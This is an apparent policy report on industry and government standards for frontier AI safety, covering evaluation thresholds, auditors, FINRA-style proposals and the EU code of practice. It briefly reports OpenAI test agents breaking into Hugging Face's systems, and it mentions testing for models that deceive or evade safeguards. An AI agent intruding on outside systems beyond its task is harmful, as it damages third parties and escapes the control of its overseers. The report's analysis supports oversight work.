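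**Thresholds** are a matter of stringency. The Forum reports a consensus on two cyber scenarios that should worry developers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. It published a similar brief on biological risks in May 2025. But members haven't agreed how much help from a model is too much, what counts as a well-protected target, or how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. The consensus is useful, but it isn't specific enough for a regulator to enforce.

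**Test methods** involve both. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in connection with cyber capabilities. Seven were each cited by only one company, and the other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, were each cited by three of the six members. The list isn't complete, but it suggests that companies rarely run the same tests. Cybench has also become too easy for the best models, since Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in it, and SWE-bench Verified measures software engineering in general.

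The same benchmark can give different results depending on how hard testers try to bring out a model's best performance. They usually give the model tools and instructions to help it, but the Forum says that developers' methods vary so much that their results are hard to compare. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best attempt. A developer that tries less hard gets a lower score and may face lighter duties, so a rule on minimum effort would affect how strict the standard is.

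Companies could agree much more easily on how to report the effort. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that outside evaluations should disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Readers could then at least see if one laboratory had allowed a model a hundred attempts and another only one.

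**The security of model weights** is mainly a question of how strict the measures should be. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In July 2024 the Forum published a brief on basic security practices, and companies broadly agree on measures such as access controls and constant monitoring. They haven't agreed which attackers those measures must stop. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that the security standard it was preparing for more dangerous models didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Companies have their own reasons to protect their weights, but Google DeepMind points out that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if other developers don't adopt them.

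A common form for **incident reports** would suit everyone, but deciding what to report is more than a compatibility problem. In its slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguished voluntary sharing among companies from formal reports to an authority, and said it has no part in mandatory reporting. It also advised against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. This advice is sensible, but it also suits companies that would like to report less.

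The definition of an incident matters just as much. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cited the break-in in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as one reason to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training. A standard that defined incidents only as misuse by customers would not have covered it.

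Companies have agreed least on **auditor qualifications**. An auditor of frontier models may need to understand both hacking and virology, and to handle information that would be dangerous to publish. The auditor also has to be independent of the developer, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, but its members still make very different promises about using them. Common qualifications would help auditors work in several countries, but it matters more that the qualifications are strict, since weak ones would let a developer hire a friendly reviewer and call the result independent.

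### What do formal AI standards require?

Companies could immediately include existing international AI standards in an agenda. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society. It must also choose controls, justify leaving out any that the standard lists, make sure that staff are competent, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

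ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It describes how an organisation can identify and analyse risks, decide which are acceptable, reduce the others and watch for changes. It does not set requirements for certification.

Neither standard limits a model's capabilities, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers that followed their own procedures could both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, even if one released a model that the other would have withheld. The outside audits of the American chemical industry's code had the same limitation.

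This is a reasonable choice for a standard that has to fit both a hospital buying software and a company training a frontier model. A certificate also gives a government useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for risk and keeps records, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

### The Appia Foundation

Some companies are trying to turn general standards like these into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation for this purpose on 17 June 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia's thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, but not Amazon, Anthropic or Meta. Some members could profit directly from more assessments, including Nemko, which tests and certifies products,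 and Armilla AI, which works in AI insurance.

Appia plans one layer of specifications that gives requirements and guidance, building on international standards and established frameworks, and a second that helps people check whether a system conforms. The specifications will come in modules, so that a company has to deal only with those relevant to its part of the product. If a developer has shown that its model conforms to the relevant modules, a bank that builds a loan-approval tool on the model can reuse that evidence and have only its own part assessed. This would save a great deal of duplicated work, but it would also carry any mistake in the developer's assessment into every product built on the model.

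OpenAI hopes that a shared technical language will help national and international institutions trust one another's work. This sounds like the transatlantic idea of "approved once, accepted everywhere", and seems to appeal to companies for much the same reason. The Linux Foundation's announcement mostly covers more ordinary uses of AI, and Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, mentions loans, schools and jobs. Appia could become important to businesses without ever writing a test for the most extreme dangers.

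Appia does have two practical advantages. It promises to make its specifications publicly available, unlike many standards bodies. Its host, the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, can also submit specifications to ISO and IEC. A format for listing software components became an international standard that way in 2021. The same route could help an industry text in the EU, because EU law recognises ISO and IEC by name.

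### Is it too early to standardise tests?

A standard prescribes a method, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone knows which method to prescribe. The Forum says it is still unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

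Companies also revise their rules much more often than standards bodies revise theirs. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy in about three months, and one change was to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. ISO and IEC usually review a published standard every five years. A standard that had adopted Anthropic's February wording would have been out of date by May.

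Supporters of early standards can reply that procedures and reports don't have to wait for the science. A developer can record which version of a model it tested, what tools the model had and how many attempts it made, even if nobody yet knows what score is dangerous. The developer can also record its predictions in advance, as drug companies did for the rat tests. Common records would also help the science mature, because researchers could compare results from different laboratories.

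This reply is a good reason to start with vocabulary, test reports and incident forms. But these are also the easiest items for companies to adopt. After agreeing on them, companies may announce a common safety standard and lose interest in the harder items. A developer could fill in every form correctly and still release a dangerous model. The companies could make it less likely that work stops there by putting a date in the agenda for agreeing on the first threshold, and by naming an outside body to set the threshold if they miss the date.

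## How could the United States endorse an industry standards body?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body to test frontier models, funded mostly by the companies that build them. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency. By December the White House had endorsed something much weaker, and three of the largest developers were planning a standards body with no federal supervisor.

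### How brokers regulate themselves

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who work in the securities industry, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for brokers in general. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to close or find another line of business. By contrast, a company can sell DNA without joining the DNA suppliers' consortium.

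Under the same Act, FINRA has to send its proposed rules to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes them for comment and decides whether they fit the law, which can take up to 240 days for a contested rule. It can also add to, change or delete rules already in force. If FINRA fines or expels a broker, the broker can ask the SEC to review the penalty and then go to a federal court.

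Even with this supervision, it is unclear how much power a private body may hold under the US Constitution. Courts have generally allowed private organisations to help enforce federal law only if a public agency stays in control. When FINRA tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities, the firm sued. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against the firm continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, leaving the broader challenge to FINRA's structure undecided.

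An AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own would invite the same challenge. The obvious protection is for a public agency to review each ban before it takes effect, but the agency would need staff who can judge within days whether a private tester has correctly interpreted a test result that suggests danger.

FINRA's critics also think it goes easy on the firms that pay for it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who says some larger brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting had found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding neglect. Even so, FINRA's record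 suggests that compulsory membership doesn't make a regulator strict.

### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary tests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

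At first the body would consult developers when designing its tests. Later it would write tests independently and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, the government could make passing the tests a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

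In his essay, Hassabis says the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he doesn't promise them a majority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he did so in an interview. A body modelled on FINRA should have at least that, since FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry.

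The proposal came a month after a crisis that gave developers a reason to want clearer rules. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and the company had to disable them worldwide. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules or protocol. With a published test, developers would know in advance what the government expects. But the government could still impose export controls on a model that passed, and the developer could have to withdraw it.

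Under Hassabis's plan, developers can pay for expert staff and computing power that a public agency would struggle to afford. The scheme would also be voluntary at first, which suits an administration that has repeatedly rejected licences for AI. Kahn reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct federal control. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI praised it more cautiously.

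The main objection is that the companies would pay the people who judge them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that independent board members are enough, and would instead divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations.

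This would protect the standards better than a few extra seats on the board. But the outside money would have to come from taxpayers or charitable foundations, and the plan would appeal much less to the White House if taxpayers paid.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the chief AI adviser at NIST, also raise a security problem that FINRA never had. A body that sees every frontier model before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Nguyen and colleagues want officials to decide, before the first dangerous result, who may see what.

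The FINRA model is also too slow for AI testing. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter, but the SEC can take most of a year to review a single contested FINRA rule. A federal supervisor could approve the procedure for choosing tests and let the industry body choose the tests themselves. That would be fast enough, but a private body would then make the most important technical choices.

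Brokers have to join FINRA because Congress passed a law. Kahn reports that the administration considered putting an AI body under the SEC. He describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority over self-regulatory organisations, but Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission similar authority over reliability standards for the electricity grid in 2005. Each agency's authority covers only one industry. The president could encourage AI developers to join a new body, but making them join would almost certainly require a new law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Hassabis gives no date for making the tests mandatory.

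### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own ideas, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares with Hassabis's. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead. They disagree mainly about who should have the final say.

| | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
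|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FINRA | Federal Aviation Administration | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would judge models | An industry-funded body, with help from federal agencies | A federal agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | An international forum with government representatives and independent experts |
| Power over a release | None at first; later, models must pass before US release | The government can block or reverse a release | Access to AI depends on following the rules |
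| What it needs to begin | Cooperation from developers | An act of Congress | Agreement among governments and companies |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposes that a qualified outsider test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could stop the release. Unlike FINRA's members, the developers would have no formal part in making the rules.

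Axios describes this as a power to block models from the first day, but Anthropic's (2026) detailed plan lists several ways to stop or deter a dangerous release and says that lawmakers could start with a lighter one. For example, the agency might have to sue the developer instead of issuing an order. It might also have to base its case on specific failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not only on its own opinion of the danger.

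These limits respond to the strongest objection to a federal agency, that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. The events of June made this easy to imagine, and Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But the more evidence an agency must collect before it can act, the longer a dangerous model may stay on the market. Anthropic's compromise would allow emergency restrictions that lapse after a set period unless a court confirms them.

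An agency also lacks the support it would need. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Choosing an industry body over an agency therefore partly means accepting a worse design because it is feasible.

OpenAI's domestic plan, which it published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let its proposed evaluator block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A developer that received a bad report could still release its model, leaving it to customers, courts or reporters to notice the problem.

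Altman's international idea is more ambitious. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes a newspaper article in which he called for a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". AI executives had discussed the idea with heads of state at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

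The forum is attractive because a government outside the United States could help write a standard, whereas Hassabis would ask that government to accept one that Americans had already written. The forum could also withhold access to the best American models, which many countries want. A country that has its own models, or can download Chinese ones for free, would lose less if it were denied access.

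Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that companies would feel bound by such a forum. He points out that international bodies on banking and money laundering succeeded because breaking their rules carried penalties. Without a penalty, he says, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and somebody can enforce them.

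### A standards authority without a supervisor

For a few days, Hassabis's plan seemed likely to win federal backing. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

Two accounts of the delay differ in emphasis. 李 (2026) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the process stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft did not have enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since officials who disliked the order could cite the opposition of two prominent companies.

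李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. The three companies had been meeting in a working group since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said the leading laboratories would have to create a safety standards body even without the government's support. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A competitor had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

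Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the planned body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Most public information about the plan comes from this report, which relies on unnamed sources. One news aggregator claimed in October that the authority had launched, but as of early December there was no reliable confirmation.

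The authority would have four main tasks, according to 李's account of the report:

- to support outside testing of models before release;
- to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- to certify independent auditors.

It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. These tasks match much of the likely common agenda, including auditor qualifications, the item on which companies had agreed least. They would also go beyond the work of the Frontier Model Forum, which has mainly described what its members do.

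The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted more tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how to divide the work or avoid duplicate tests.

CAISI could sensibly run the tests that require secret information, such as those on nuclear weapons, while the authority standardises the rest. But CAISI was hard to plan around. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that the unit had lost influence in disputes between federal departments. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

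The companies say they modelled the authority on FINRA, but it would lack the two things that give FINRA its power: a law that requires firms to join and an agency that can overrule it. Stan adds that nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round of evaluations, so the companies most sceptical of new rules could stay out without penalty.

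There is still a reasonable case for starting this way, as the nuclear companies and the DNA suppliers did. A working authority would give Congress something to build on, and the companies can't be blamed for Congress not having passed a law. However, the authority's founders would have to discipline one another without a public regulator behind them, while each was trying to overtake the other two.

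The choice of leaders could make some difference. 李 reports that the working group considered well-known figures for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR. Some of these people had not yet been approached. A respected chair could embarrass a company by resigning, but could use that sanction only once.

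### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the authority, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It says each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, assign an internal team to verify this, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

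AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage* says the document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no penalties or deadlines. It argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The companies had spent September asking for binding federal rules, but the document they then signed was weaker than what any of them had requested.

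The companies could answer that Meta and Nvidia would not have signed anything stronger. Huang had called warnings about AI "irresponsible" two weeks earlier, and by signing he committed Nvidia to an outside auditor. The accord covers six companies, twice as many as the planned authority would cover.

The accord gained some dates on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the companies. CNA (2026) lists what they agreed:

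| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

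Deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, which was difficult in September. However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, but the authority that would certify auditors may not open until 2027. Each company will therefore probably choose its first auditor without common rules on what the auditor must know, how independent it must be, or how much it may see. One company could hire specialists who test its models for weeks, another could hire an accounting firm that reads its policies, and both could report that they had met the deadline.

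The accord amounts to co-signing and has the usual weaknesses of that form of endorsement. It also endorses company procedures rather than technical standards, because it doesn't specify which tests a model should undergo or what result would be too dangerous. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models carefully but have no basis for objecting to the results.

The promises might still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a developer that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't. The FTC was already investigating several AI companies when they signed the accord. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns disclosure and the containment of AI agents, which are close to the accord's subjects.

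The administration could also endorse the accord more strongly without Congress, for instance by requiring federal suppliers of AI to comply with it. A more lasting change would need a law, and the accord says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central thinks such a law is what the companies really want. If Congress copied the accord, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new teams and auditors. That is a good reason to exempt small developers from a law, as Hassabis and Anthropic both propose, but it doesn't justify exempting the largest ones from audits.

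### Licensed auditors

Instead of endorsing a single industry body, the government could license several private organisations to check AI developers and withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. In the best-known version, proposed by Clark and Hadfield, each developer would have to buy the services of one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and quality, which would give them a reason to find better tests. A body like FINRA lacks that reason because its members cannot switch to a competitor.

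In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that chose to apply. In return, certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, took a similar approach. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

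Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join voluntarily and lets them plan for a known cost. But it weakens one of the few pressures to do more than the certificate requires. A developer that knows of a danger the certifier missed would save money by keeping quiet. Anthropic's framework instead proposes that compliance with federal rules should give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour.

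Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, and would give people a way to report misconduct. The measure is modest, but it addresses a problem that the White House accord leaves open, which is that almost anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor.

Illinois went further than registration in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of the developers it covers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this the main difference from the transparency laws in California and New York. Since the large developers sell throughout the country, a requirement in one big state can change how they work everywhere. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presents OpenAI's support for such laws as "reverse federalism", in which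 states agree on a common approach that Congress later adopts. The usual objection is that each state may instead write a different law. An international agenda faces a further difficulty, because a state can require audits but can't negotiate a trade agreement under which the EU accepts them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply the idea nationally. It would make CAISI a permanent body by law and have it license "independent verification organizations". Each large frontier developer would have to retain one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The organisation would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, and would report to CAISI. The bill was still before a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

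The bill's most valuable feature is the check on whether a framework is good enough. Unlike an auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a verifier could reject the developer's own idea of acceptable risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. In effect, the bill could give an industry agenda a route to official use, because companies could agree on a test and verifiers could adopt it, if they found it convincing, without a vote in Congress.

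Opponents disagree about whether the bill is too strict or too weak. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. That draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, which could be cheaper for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue than delaying a release by a day. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If Congress overrode Illinois's law and then failed to fund CAISI properly, developers could face less scrutiny than before.

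The main weakness of licensed auditors is that a developer can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of three auditors has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, and their errors are independent. If a developer can use whichever of the three passes its model, the chance that a dangerous model gets through rises to about 27 per cent. Auditors that want repeat business also have a reason to become less demanding. Anthropic suggests that public agencies rate the auditors and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. This would keep the chance at 10 per cent in the example. It would also remove much of the competition for customers that Clark and Hadfield rely on, though auditors could still compete for a good rating.

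Fathom, which has promoted verification bodies in several states, answers that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This serious threat to a private business may well be enough for ordinary faults, because failures are frequent and officials can compare verifiers' records. But a verifier could do careless work on the rarest and worst dangers for years before anything went wrong, and the first evidence against it might be a disaster. To find careless verifiers earlier, CAISI would have to repeat some of their tests itself, which would require more staff and steadier leadership than it had in 2026.

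## How does the European Union take up standards that industry helps to write?

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, while the United States has no such law at federal level. The Act describes these duties in general terms, so a more detailed text has to set out what developers should do. Companies can help write that text, and the European Commission decides how much legal weight to give it. For frontier models, the Commission has so far given weight to a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts wrote.

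### Three routes under the AI Act

The EU AI Act treats high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. It classes the most capable general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk, and Article 55 requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can use three kinds of text to show that they have met these requirements.

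| | Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Common specification (Article 41) | Code of practice (Article 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | The Commission | In 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Who approves it | National standards bodies adopt it, then the Commission cites it | The Commission and a committee of member states | The Commission, advised by the member states' AI Board |
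| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, with no presumption |
| In use for frontier models | No | No | Yes |

The companies would gain most from a harmonised standard, because following one gives them a presumption of conformity with the law. The presumption covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, according to *Article 40* in the online copy of the law kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on testing for cyberattacks would give a developer no protection on biological weapons.

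The Commission can write a common specification only when the normal process has failed. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, it must first have asked the standards organisations for a harmonised standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A developer can still use another method if it shows that the method is at least as good. The Commission repeals the specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. For frontier models, the Commission therefore can't write a common specification until it has asked for a standard.

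Codes of practice are more flexible. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can invite developers and national authorities to help draw up a code. Academics, civil society and others can support the work. The Commission then judges whether the code covers the Act's duties. If it finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules of its own.

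An older text of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute keeps online, allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted this power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and that formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission can therefore no longer extend an adequate code to developers that refuse to sign it.

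### Who wrote the code?

The idea of codes of practice for general-purpose models apparently came from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act. Neither the member states nor the European Parliament had originally proposed such codes. The three governments opposed untested rules for general-purpose models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, which European standards could supplement later.

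The companies had less control over the code than self-regulation would have given them. The European Commission had 13 independent experts draft it, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. Nine of the experts led work on the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Developers, civil society groups and other specialists commented on several drafts. This gave developers about as much say as medical device companies now have in their field, and less than drug companies have in theirs. Developers also influenced the code through their own safety frameworks, since the experts made such a framework the code's first commitment.

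The experts took nine months to write the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before developers' duties began. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". An American industry body that wants European endorsement will therefore be competing with a text that the experts also hope will be used abroad.

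### What the safety chapter requires

The code has twelve commitments, ten of them in the safety and security chapter. Developers that sign the chapter have to do the following as they build and release a model:

1. **Write a safety framework.** The developer explains when it will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as the risk grows. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.
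2. **Run quick tests during development.** The developer chooses the points at which to run them, for example after a certain amount of training.
3. **Carry out a full assessment before release.** The developer must always consider four dangers, which ALLAI (2025) lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
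4. **Report to the AI Office.** The developer sends a Model Report with its findings before it puts the model on the market.
5. **Watch for problems after release.** The developer reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on how severe they are. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

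The incident-reporting deadlines partly address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines prevent thorough analysis, because a developer can send what it knows in the first days and explain the causes later.

The chapter also lets the AI Office compare a company's own promises with its conduct. Anthropic could rewrite its policy in February 2026 without anyone's permission, and it still can. But a signatory to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has to record how and why it changed its framework, keep the framework at least up to the state of the art, and review it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market.

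However, the experts did not define how much risk is acceptable. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore both sign the code even though a model might cross their cyber thresholds at different times. The AI Office, a public authority, sees the criteria and can challenge them, which does not happen under an ordinary management standard.

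The experts were more specific about security. A developer must name the kinds of attacker its safeguards are meant to stop, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that these include insiders. Anthropic signed the code after leaving sophisticated insiders out of its own security standard, so the AI Office has good reason to ask how the company now handles that threat.

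Industry methods can also gain influence under the code without an amendment. Signatories accept that they will often have to match the state of the art, which leading developers largely create. If several signatories adopt a better way to test for cyberattacks, the AI Office can reasonably ask the others why they haven't done the same. If a developer shows that a cheaper method is equally safe, it can expect the method to count as an advance that others should consider. This rewards companies for doing good work together, but if the leading developers all settle for a weak test, the AI Office would need its own experts to recognise the weakness.

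### Who signed, and what did they gain?

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board found the code to be an adequate voluntary way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. About 26 companies signed at the start. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

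Meta refused to sign the European Commission's AI Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Meta's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed but expressed concern about the effect of EU rules on innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories either.

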